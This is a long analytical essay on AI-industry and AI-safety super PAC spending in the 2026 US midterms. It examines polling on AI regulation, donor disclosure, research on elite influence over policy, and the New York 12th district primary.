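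But in February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gave its 5,119 respondents the option of saying that AI's effects on society over the next 20 years would be equally good and bad, and 31% chose it. Another 40% expected a negative effect, and 16% expected a positive one. Pessimists clearly outnumber optimists with or without that option, but they are a majority only without it.

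Pew Research Center (2025) found that half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, up from 37% in 2021. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to feel this way.

Industry donors can find some encouragement in the polls too. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that most people think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and about four in ten think it is very or extremely important. But when pollsters ask about the trade-off directly, people tend to choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead as a result.

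The polling result most favorable to the industry concerns who should write the rules. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and 33% were unsure. This gives some support to Nathan Leamer's claim of "broad public demand" for a national policy. But people who want Congress to lead may not want it to cancel state laws before it has passed strong ones of its own.

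In Pew's February survey, 67% also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI well. A majority for "more regulation" can therefore include many people who would distrust any particular law. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's AI policies.

### How much voters care

Support for AI rules is broad, but few voters treated AI as urgent until late in the campaign. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts thought AI should be Congress's top priority. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) also found that 1% considered it the country's biggest issue, and only 4% put it first or second. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, though no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous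 year.

By November about a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, and about half said the same of high prices. The AI figure isn't comparable with the earlier 1% who chose AI as their top priority, because voters could call several issues crucial but choose only one top priority.

Voters' low interest in AI makes it harder to claim that they chose a Congress to regulate it, but it also helps explain why industry money could be effective. A legislator who ignores her voters on an issue few of them think about will probably lose few votes, while a super PAC focused only on that issue can make her lose many. Polls showing low interest therefore give some support to the counterweight argument.

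### Where voters and safety donors differ

The worries people mention about AI are mostly everyday problems. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a December 2025 survey of 1,800 registered voters, found that 69% agreed AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities and 63% agreed it would expose young people to harmful content online. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 7 in 10 adults expected AI to reduce jobs. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2026), voters thought by 63% to 13% that AI hurt privacy more than it helped.

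Data centres have provoked the strongest reaction. Besides the 70% who told Gallup they would oppose one in their area, 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose one in their community. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the same poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards that Carson co-founded, polled 2,202 registered voters in July (ARI, 2026). It found that 77% were concerned that data centres would raise electricity bills, and 77% were concerned about officials making deals without public input.

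Safety donors are usually concerned with different dangers. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it mentioned jobs and children in general terms, but the specific measures it listed were transparency from developers of powerful models, export controls on chips, and rules to prevent AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Many of the individual donors also worry that people could lose control of advanced AI.

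Voters support action on these dangers in polls. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) summarised a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules. The poll found that 72% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted mandatory safety tests before a model's release, and more than 80% of each wanted a guaranteed off switch and action by Congress on loss of control. But few people would object to an off switch that had no downsides for them. A better test of support would describe a specific law, its costs and the arguments against it.

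Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. If so, safety donors and opponents of data centres have more in common than they appear to. An August survey of 1,000 adults provides only modest support for this. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reported that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain their views in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed general distrust of AI and the industry.

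Some of this opposition may also be weakly held. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) found that net support rose by 31 points when voters learned that modern data centres recycle water.

| Claim about public opinion | Poll result | Reported by | Support for safety donors' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should do more about AI | 68% say it has done "too little" | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Broad |
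| Developers should have to test models before release | 72% in each party agree | Tech.co | Broad, though an advocacy group ran the poll |
| Congress should make AI its top priority | 1% agree | Navigator Research | Thin |
| States should lead on AI rules | 15% agree, and 52% prefer the federal government | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Thin |
| New data centres should be kept out of voters' communities | 76% would oppose one | Nazzaro and Frazin | None, because Anthropic did not list this among its aims |

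Safety donors can fairly claim that most people agree with them about testing and oversight, but not that their priorities came from the public.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Donors might still turn vague support into a mandate by making AI an election issue. A candidate who campaigns on AI safeguards and wins can reasonably claim that voters approved of those safeguards. But many of the advertisements the two networks paid for did not mention AI.

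For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that both networks changed their message about President Trump to suit the audience. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's arms supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with opposite messages about Trump. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

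The study covered online video, not the networks' mailings or television ads, but other reporting suggests that the pattern was wider. The Los Angeles Times described mailings and text messages from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that attacked Alex Bores for having worked at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency. ArcaMax (2026) found the text of both sides' ads so generic that it could almost have been written by AI.

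Each network has a separate arm for each party, so the same donors can attack Trump in one district and praise him in another. The donors are not lying about their own views, because they have no common position on Trump. But voters who respond to these ads are choosing a candidate because of Trump, so their votes do not show what they think of AI.

A campaign consultant might answer that every interest group does this. Trade unions advertise about health care, and an ad is supposed to win votes, not measure support for a policy. Voters can also look up a candidate's position on AI. Gober's website, for instance, listed American dominance in AI as one of his main priorities. This is a fair defence of the ads as campaigning, but it means any mandate comes from what the candidate told voters, not from the ads the donors paid for.

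McAdams shows how loose the connection can be. Leading the Future was one of his biggest supporters, but he told Bloomberg that he wanted "federal guardrails" so that AI would be developed carefully. His voters might well agree with him, but the ads don't show that they do.

Even voters with strong views on AI often voted for other reasons. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, while most opponents of data centres overall voted for Democrats. Election results are therefore a much weaker measure of public opinion on AI policy than polls, and neither network's win count measures public approval.

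### Valerie Foushee's primary

Safety donors would have had little reason to enter the Democratic primary in North Carolina's Fourth District if they were only defending popular policies against the industry. The district, which includes Durham and Chapel Hill, is safely Democratic. Public First backed the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, a county commissioner endorsed by Bernie Sanders.

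Foushee's work on AI for House Democrats makes her a credible supporter of AI rules. After the general election, she promised to regulate chatbots and demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards for generative AI".

But Allam also criticised the AI industry. She supported a moratorium on new data centres, as Sanders did, and objected to AI money in the race. Her views on testing frontier models, an issue that matters more to safety donors, are less clear. On the available evidence, voters were choosing between two supporters of regulation with different priorities, and Allam was closer to the public on data centres, the AI issue that aroused most opposition.

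Majority support for AI regulation in general doesn't show which candidate voters prefer in a contest like this, because that majority includes supporters of both. Nobody can show that Public First's $1.6 million decided the result, though that much money could easily matter in a close House primary. If it did decide the result, a few safety donors chose which kind of AI regulation the district's voters would get.

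### Democracy by coincidence

A government can give people what they want without responding to them. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used the phrase "democracy by coincidence" for cases where the public gets its way only because the wealthy want the same thing.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 policy proposals that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

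| Whose preferences | Link with adoption, considered alone | Link with adoption, after accounting for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Policies that middle-income people liked were more likely to pass, but this link almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

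AI safeguards could follow the same pattern. Suppose Congress considers ten AI measures and most voters support eight of them. Safety donors support and pay to promote six of those eight, and Congress passes those six. Congress seems to have given voters most of what they wanted. But if it would have dropped one of the six had the donors stopped supporting it, even though voters still wanted it, then the donors controlled which measures passed.

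Other researchers have disputed how often American politics works like this. Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that middle-income and affluent people tend to rank policies in the same order, even when their levels of support differ. If 55% of one group and 70% of the other support a policy, it may still be near the top of both groups' lists. Enns found that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had listened only to the middle class.

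Omar Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) questioned the statistical method. The two groups' opinions are so similar that their effects are hard to separate, and Bashir's simulations suggested that the model greatly underestimates the influence of middle-income people. He also pointed out that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in whether policies passed, so even its dominant group had limited control over the result.

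In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien simply counted how often the affluent and the middle class got the policies they wanted. Majorities of both groups agreed on almost 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Gilens and Page replied that this count discards useful information, since many of those 185 disagreements were small. In an earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens examined proposals on which support among the affluent and the middle class differed by at least 10 points. The views of the affluent still predicted the result, but those of the middle class did not.

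The critics have shown that the data cannot support the popular claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but this does not establish that large donors lack influence, because the study did not measure them. Its affluent respondents had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is closer to the income of a well-paid professional than to that of a donor like Marc Andreessen. Gilens and Page may also be wrong about how often democracy by coincidence occurs and still be right that it is a poor kind of democracy, since voters who depend on donors agreeing with them have no protection when the donors disagree.

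The obvious place to look for such a disagreement in AI policy is data centres, which neither network set out to stop. Talking Points Memo reported that voters approved limits on them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters cannot settle federal rules for AI developers this way, because the United States has no national referendum.

### What technology founders want

Whether rich people in technology agree with the public depends heavily on the issue. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology company founders and leaders and compared them with other donors and the public. The founders supported higher taxes on the rich, programmes for the poor, and liberal social policies, much as Democrats did. But they were far more conservative about regulating business, and many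 wanted trade unions to have less influence.

Financial interest alone does not explain this mixture, since higher taxes would cost the founders money. Broockman and colleagues concluded that the mixture came partly from values people held before they became rich. They found that Stanford students studying computer science were already more sceptical of regulation than those studying biology.

The survey predates the current debate about AI, so it cannot show what these founders would think of mandatory model testing, but it does suggest that safety donors are unusual. If technology founders in general gained influence over Congress, voters would probably get more of what they want on health care and less on regulation. The current agreement between the public and some donors with AI fortunes depends on the views of a small, atypical group, and those views could change as the group's wealth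 and interests change.

### What popular support can justify

The policies safety donors support often match majority opinion, but the match can be a coincidence, and saying the donors have a mandate is too strong. Most voters didn't choose candidates because of AI, many of the ads never mentioned it, and the donors' priorities only partly overlap with the public's.

The argument holds in a narrower case, when money helps a legislator support a specific measure that most of her voters want but that she would otherwise abandon because of a threat from the industry. Voters' opinion then helps determine the outcome, because the donors remove an obstacle and do not choose the policy. Mandatory safety testing could meet this condition if neutral polls confirmed the AI Policy Institute's result. The defence of Bores comes closest in 2026, since he was known for his AI law when Leading the Future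 attacked him, although he still lost. The support for Foushee doesn't qualify on the available evidence.

This version of the argument also makes the safety donors' claim depend on public opinion. If most Americans came to think that AI rules were too strict, the same argument would favour industry donors, who could say that they were protecting legislators from a rich minority. Many safety donors would probably keep spending anyway, because they believe the danger is real whatever voters think, but they would then have to defend their influence on the grounds that they were right.

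## Whether voters could find out who was paying

Voters can judge a donor's claim to be right or on their side only if they know who the donor is. Both networks advertised under names that revealed little, such as "Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy PAC." A voter had to look up a committee's federal filings to see who funded it, and what the filings showed depended on the network and the date.

### Tracing a gift to Leading the Future

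Greg Brockman's $12.5 million is easy to follow most of the way. Leading the Future's filings list his name, the amount and the date. The committee then sends money to its affiliates, and both sides report the transfers. By 14 October it had sent $47 million to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The committees pool their money, so nobody can match Brockman's gift to a particular advertisement. But a voter who looks up Think Big, one of the affiliates, can find that its main funder is Leading the Future, and then look up that committee's donors.

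The affiliates also took some money directly. Campaign Legal Center (2026) noted in a complaint to the FEC that American Mission had received $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which seems to belong to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

Even public records can mislead. The complaint lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. With the Brockmans' $25 million, that makes $125 million, but Leading the Future had reported receipts of only about $76 million by mid-October. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported in January that the two founders had given $12.5 million each. In April, its *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported another $25 million from the pair, for a total of $50 million. The complaint seems to have counted their money twice,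 perhaps because committees must list some company gifts under both the company and its owners. Koltai also attributed $125 million to the filings. Most voters would struggle to read the filings correctly if a specialist watchdog and an investigative reporter can both overstate the total by $50 million.

Donors are much harder to trace at Build American AI, the network's allied nonprofit. Leading the Future helps fund it, but Transformer thought the nonprofit almost certainly had other donors, whose names it does not have to publish. *The Influence Machine*, a blog post drawing on reporting by WIRED, described how a marketing agency working from the nonprofit's brief offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. The agency chose influencers with left-leaning audiences and supplied sample scripts, but the videos did not disclose who had paid for them. Unlike voters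 who see a super PAC's advertisement, people watching these videos might not have known they were seeing advertising.

### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's affiliates also concealed who they were paying. By the end of April, Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either, and no clients outside the network. By late October 2026, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis.

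Each super PAC reported buying consulting, television advertisements, text messages and other services from a single new company, which presumably hired other firms to do the work. This arrangement hides the suppliers rather than the donors. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee does not have to name its contractor's suppliers if the contractor is a separate business that negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that neither company meets this test and that the super PACs should have named those suppliers.

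Suppliers' names can matter to voters. In 1996 Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana, paid a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide the company's link to the white supremacist David Duke. Supplier records can also reveal illegal coordination, for instance if the same consultant plans advertisements for both a candidate and a supposedly independent super PAC.

Leading the Future told WIRED that its methods are legal, in a statement reported by Bot Mutiny. Nobody has ruled on the complaint. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Can a President Control a Super PAC?*, only two of the FEC's six seats were filled in September, too few for a formal meeting. Even a full commission might not agree with the Campaign Legal Center. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name a supplier paid by its contractor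 only if the contractor did nothing but pass on the money.

### Tracing a gift to Public First

If a donor's money reaches Jobs and Democracy PAC through the nonprofit Public First Action, the super PAC's filings list only the nonprofit. Voters could see the donor's name if the money went directly to the super PAC, as Dario Amodei's and Michael Cohen's did to the network's lead super PAC.

The law forbids giving in someone else's name, so donors may not use a nonprofit purely to hide their identity. *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*, by the Washington ethics watchdog CREW, alleged that this had happened in Alaska's Senate race. But a nonprofit can lawfully pass on money from its general funds, and an outsider can rarely tell whether a donor asked it to. Public First Action also does advocacy work of its own, and there is no evidence that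 it broke this rule.

In April, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money had come through the nonprofit from unnamed donors. Anthropic's restricted gift could not have been the source. By 30 September, Transformer had listed $15.4 million from the nonprofit to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $1 million to the lead super PAC. In November, Koltai reported the same two figures and another $7.9 million to Defending Our Values. The total was $24.3 million, more than four times the April figure. It excludes any transfers made shortly before the election.

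By the end of September, named individuals had given the lead super PAC $3.9 million and the other two much less. For each dollar from a named person, the super PACs therefore received roughly five or six dollars from people the public could not identify.

Public First was more open about its suppliers, at least in one April filing, in which Jobs and Democracy PAC named Bryson Gillette as the firm it paid $18,000 to produce an advertisement. But the FEC also asked the PAC whether it had reported some of its spending on time, and the PAC acknowledged the concern in its reply.

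### Anthropic's restricted gifts and the ban on contractors

Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, but for two months the public misunderstood how its money could be used. When the company announced its first $20 million in February, news outlets including Bloomberg and the Washington Post assumed that some of it would pay for campaign advertisements. In April, Transformer revealed that Anthropic had prohibited use of the money in federal elections, a restriction that neither the company nor Public First had disclosed. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. When Anthropic announced a second gift in July, it stated the restrictions on both.

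The ban applies to any company that has or is negotiating a federal contract, and covers gifts to super PACs as well as to candidates. It is meant to stop officials from demanding donations in return for government work. In 2017 the FEC fined Suffolk Construction $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Hillary Clinton while it held a federal contract. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so the ban probably covered it when it made the first gift. Anthropic may therefore have restricted the gift as much for legal caution as to stay out of elections, although it has not given the ban as its reason.

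OpenAI won a similar Pentagon contract, but the ban does not stop a contractor's executives from giving their own money. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, which matters legally and also distances the company from the campaign. The same is true of Amodei's $1 million. Voters may reasonably see less difference between personal and company money, since both men help run companies that the resulting laws would affect.

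Transformer reported that Perplexity is a government contractor, but that its $100,000 gift to Leading the Future came from Perplex AI, a technically separate entity. In a case about Chevron, the FEC accepted that a parent company could give even though a separate subsidiary held government contracts. Perplexity's arrangement may be lawful on similar grounds, and the two names are close enough that the connection is easy to guess.

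### Whether restricted money frees other money

A donor who pays for a group's public education work can also help its campaign work. If Public First Action had already planned to spend $40 million from other donors on public education, Anthropic's gifts would let it spend that money on something else.

The tax limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work adds to this effect. Lawyers usually put the limit at just under half of the group's spending, though Transformer noted that it could be lower in practice. To give $24.3 million to super PACs, Public First Action would need to spend slightly more than that on other work. Without Anthropic, the other donors would have to provide about $49 million to pay for both, but they would need to provide only the $24.3 million if Anthropic's $40 million covered all the other work.

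It is unclear whether the group needed this help. Published accounts don't show whether the $80 million it claimed to have raised by the end of June included only Anthropic's first gift or also the second, which Anthropic announced three weeks later. If it included only the first, other donors had given about $60 million, enough for both kinds of work. If it included both, they had given only about $40 million, too little to support transfers of that size without Anthropic.

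The restriction prevents Anthropic's money from paying for advertisements that urge people to vote for a candidate, but other advertisements can also help candidates. Transformer described one that told viewers "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged them to call him in support of AI safeguards. Tax rules do not necessarily count this as political activity, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. There is no public record of whether Anthropic's money paid for it.

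The mistaken belief that Anthropic was funding campaigns may also have helped Public First. Transformer pointed out that it made the group look like a credible rival to Leading the Future and might have reassured politicians who wanted to support AI rules. The mistake went uncorrected for two months, which misinformed the legislators Public First was trying to influence as well as voters.

### Which network was more open, and when

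Leading the Future was more open about its donors throughout the campaign. Fortune (2025) reported the group's main backers when the group launched in August 2025, and its filings gave their names and amounts five months later. The difference was especially large for the New York primary in June, when the networks spent the most. By then, Leading the Future had disclosed the donors of nearly all the outside money it would raise. Around that time, Citation Needed showed $16 million in spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC but only $2.9 million in receipts, because committees report their donors later than their advertising.

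| Date in 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| End of January | Filings name donors of about $50 million | Anthropic has not yet announced its first gift |
| Mid-April | Filings name donors of about $75 million | Filings name six individual donors, but at least $5.5 million comes from unnamed ones |
| June, around the New York primary | Main donors still on record | Jobs and Democracy PAC shows $16 million spent and $2.9 million raised |
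| Early November | Nearly all donors named, but $38.7 million has gone through companies that obscure the suppliers | At least $24.3 million comes from unnamed donors |

The reporting calendar caused some of the delay. Jobs and Democracy PAC's last report before the primary covered donations up to 3 June. It received $2 million from the lead super PAC on 12 June, too late for that report, and the public learned of Amodei's gift to the lead super PAC only in July. There is no evidence that Public First planned the timing, but some groups do plan theirs. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* accused the super PAC Lead Left of using reporting deadlines to hide its donors until after the primaries it was trying to influence, while acknowledging that this was legal.

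Overall, Public First did worse at disclosure, because voters usually have more reason to care who funded an advertisement than who filmed it. But Leading the Future was not fully open either, given its payments through the Delaware companies and the influencer videos.

### Whether names change voters' minds

The Supreme Court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules than spending limits. In *Buckley* it accepted that voters have an interest in knowing "where political campaign money comes from and how it is spent". In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules, and the majority reasoned that transparency would help voters decide how much weight to give each speaker. Unlimited spending is therefore easier to defend if voters know who is speaking, and anonymous donors on either side weaken that defence.

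Several experiments suggest that voters use this information when they get it. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed participants an outside group's advertisement attacking a candidate. Participants who also received information about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate, though this depended partly on how they received it. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack advertisements from unfamiliar groups were more persuasive than the same attacks from a candidate, and that naming the donors reduced this advantage.

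David Primo's *Information at the Margin* (2013) was less encouraging. He gave participants different materials about a ballot measure and found that information about campaign funding added almost nothing once they had other ways to learn which groups supported each side. Ballot measures differ from contests between candidates, but the result suggests that disclosure matters most when voters know little else. Voters in a House primary with unfamiliar candidates and advertisements that never mention AI are in roughly that position.

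None of these studies tested AI donors. Participants received the donor information during the experiment, while a real voter would have to look it up or hear it from a journalist. Publishing names in a federal database probably has a much smaller effect than putting them in the advertisement.

Bot Mutiny reported on a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, commissioned by Guardrails Alliance. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed her. That share may be too high, because people often overestimate how much one fact would change their vote, and because the sponsor was a rival campaigning against AI-backed candidates. The result still gives both networks a reason to avoid attention, since voters might treat either one as an "AI super PAC".

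### The case for anonymity

Donors have sometimes had good reasons to stay anonymous. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, because people known to be members had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. In *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982), the Court exempted a small party from campaign disclosure because its supporters faced harassment. Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla in 2014 after criticism of his $1,000 donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage.

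A safety donor could have similar worries. An OpenAI engineer who gave to Public First might fear for her career, because she would be opposing a network funded by the company's president. A business owner who depends on federal contracts might not want to anger an administration that had attacked Anthropic over AI rules. Industry donors could also face boycotts or lose friends now that AI is unpopular. The Campaign Legal Center suggested that even Leading the Future's suppliers might have wanted to avoid public scrutiny, or pressure from politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party.

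But some employees of rival companies did give under their own names. Transformer's tracker lists $5,000 from Dillon Bowen of OpenAI and $50,000 from Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs. These examples don't show that the risk is small, because others may have been more afraid and stayed away or given anonymously. Public First has not publicly made this argument. It told Transformer that its policy was not to comment on its donors, and Cohen said only that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

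The argument for anonymity is strongest for people with little power to protect themselves. Someone who gives $5 million is usually less vulnerable than a member of the NAACP in 1950s Alabama, and has a much larger effect on other people's lives. People who try to influence an election should also expect some criticism, which is different from retaliation. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in *Doe v. Reed* (2010) that having to stand up in public for one's political acts "fosters civic courage, without which democracy is doomed".

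Anonymity can help prevent corruption if it hides donors from politicians. In *Voting with Dollars* (2002), the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed sending private donations through a blind trust, so that candidates could not know whom to reward. A donor to a 501(c)(4), by contrast, can stay hidden from voters while privately telling a legislator about the gift.

A disclosure law can protect vulnerable donors without keeping every donor anonymous. Arizona voters approved one in 2022 that requires large campaign spenders in state and local elections to name the original source of contributions over $5,000, even if the money passed through several organisations. Donors can object before a group uses their money for campaign advertising, and can keep their names private if they show a serious risk of physical harm. A similar federal rule would have revealed most of Public First's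 large election donors and covered any campaign advertising by Build American AI. Public First could provide much of this disclosure voluntarily by asking large donors who want to influence elections to give directly to its super PACs.

### Whether openness would satisfy the egalitarian critic

Egalitarians have good reason to want donors' names published, since citizens cannot object to a concentration of power they don't know about. But disclosure does not remove that concentration. Leading the Future named nearly all its donors, and four people still provided about $75 million.

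Disclosure can make large donations more powerful. Leading the Future gains from announcing its fundraising totals and showing which investors could add to them, because legislators can only fear money they know about. Publishing every donor's name would help voters judge the advertisements, but it could also help donors influence legislators before anyone votes.

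## Whether opposing money cancels out

The two networks spent heavily on opposite sides of one race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026. If rival donors' spending cancels out, it should have done so there. Safety donors outspent the industry by about two to one, but their candidate lost.

### The race for New York's 12th district

The district covers Manhattan from about 14th Street to 110th Street and is safely Democratic, so the winner of the primary was almost certain to go to Congress. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring after 34 years. At least eight Democrats ran to replace him, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican known for criticising President Trump.

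Alex Bores, 35, had represented part of the Upper East Side in the state assembly since 2023. He trained as a computer scientist and spent about five years at Palantir, which he says he left over its work for immigration enforcement. Leading the Future made him its first target because of the RAISE Act. AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) reported that the network attacked him even though it had accepted the softened version of the law that the governor signed. This suggests the campaign was at least partly a warning to other legislators.

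His main rival was Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Lasher had worked for Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him.

| Date | Spent by Leading the Future against Bores | Spent by AI safety groups for Bores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $450,000 | Bloomberg Government |
| 4 June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
| 23 June | $8.2 million | $19.4 million | Nguyen |

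Leading the Future had a clear advantage in February, when Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First's Democratic arm was entering the race. By early June, Transformer's tracker showed the safety groups slightly ahead. The safety groups then spent about $14 million in the last three weeks, while Leading the Future spent about $4 million.

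Published totals differ because they cover different groups. NDTV Profit's figures of $8 million and $15 million cover only the two networks. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* attributed just over $13 million to Public First's Democratic arm, which fits the lower total. The article reached more than $19 million by including two other super PACs, You Can Push Back ($3.3 million) and DREAM NYC ($2.5 million).

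Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded You Can Push Back. AI workers and people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, funded DREAM NYC. Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 of the $402,510 that DREAM NYC had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to Bores's campaign.

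The largest donor on Lasher's side, Michael Bloomberg, had no connection to either AI network. Bloomberg, who had employed Lasher while mayor, put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future put at least $18 million into supporting Lasher or opposing Bores, close to the $19.4 million supporting Bores. Safety donors went far beyond a counterweight if only the AI networks are compared, but the contest was nearly even if all the large donors are included. Both comparisons are valid, but voters saw the spending from all the large donors.

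### Undisclosed accounts and DREAM NYC

The pro-Bores super PACs could legally plan with one another but not with Bores. Shortly before the vote, Schlossberg suggested that fake accounts were promoting Bores online. Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, reported that Politico investigated the claim and verified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting Bores. Politico found signs that the accounts were connected to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. Politico also asked DREAM NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC whether they were responsible.

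That DREAM NYC was asked is not evidence that it was involved, and nothing reported here shows that it ran the accounts or coordinated with the campaign. The stronger concern is disclosure. If You Can Push Back did pay for the posts, voters were watching advertisements that looked like the opinions of ordinary supporters, much like the influencer videos that Build American AI funded on the other side.

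### How each side explained the result

Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 34%, and Schlossberg came third with about 11%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who opposed any regulation of their industry. Leading the Future did not claim credit and issued a general statement about its policy goals. Before the vote, its co-leader Josh Vlasto had told AP that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. That was true of Anthropic's investors and staff, but not of the company's own gift, which was restricted.

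Bores's opponents made the same accusation during the campaign. In a debate reported by Fortune (2026), Lasher agreed it was bad for an AI company to spend millions against Bores, but said Bores was telling "half the story" because other wealthy people were paying to elect him. The money meant to protect Bores from attacks therefore also gave his rivals grounds to criticize him. The fight between the two networks may even have helped Lasher, who could present himself as independent of both.

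Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had failed. He said in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that Public First had wanted to boast of electing "a vocal AI regulation champion". Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat went to Lasher, another supporter of AI rules, who had promised to back a national moratorium on new data centres and to oppose government use of AI for mass surveillance.

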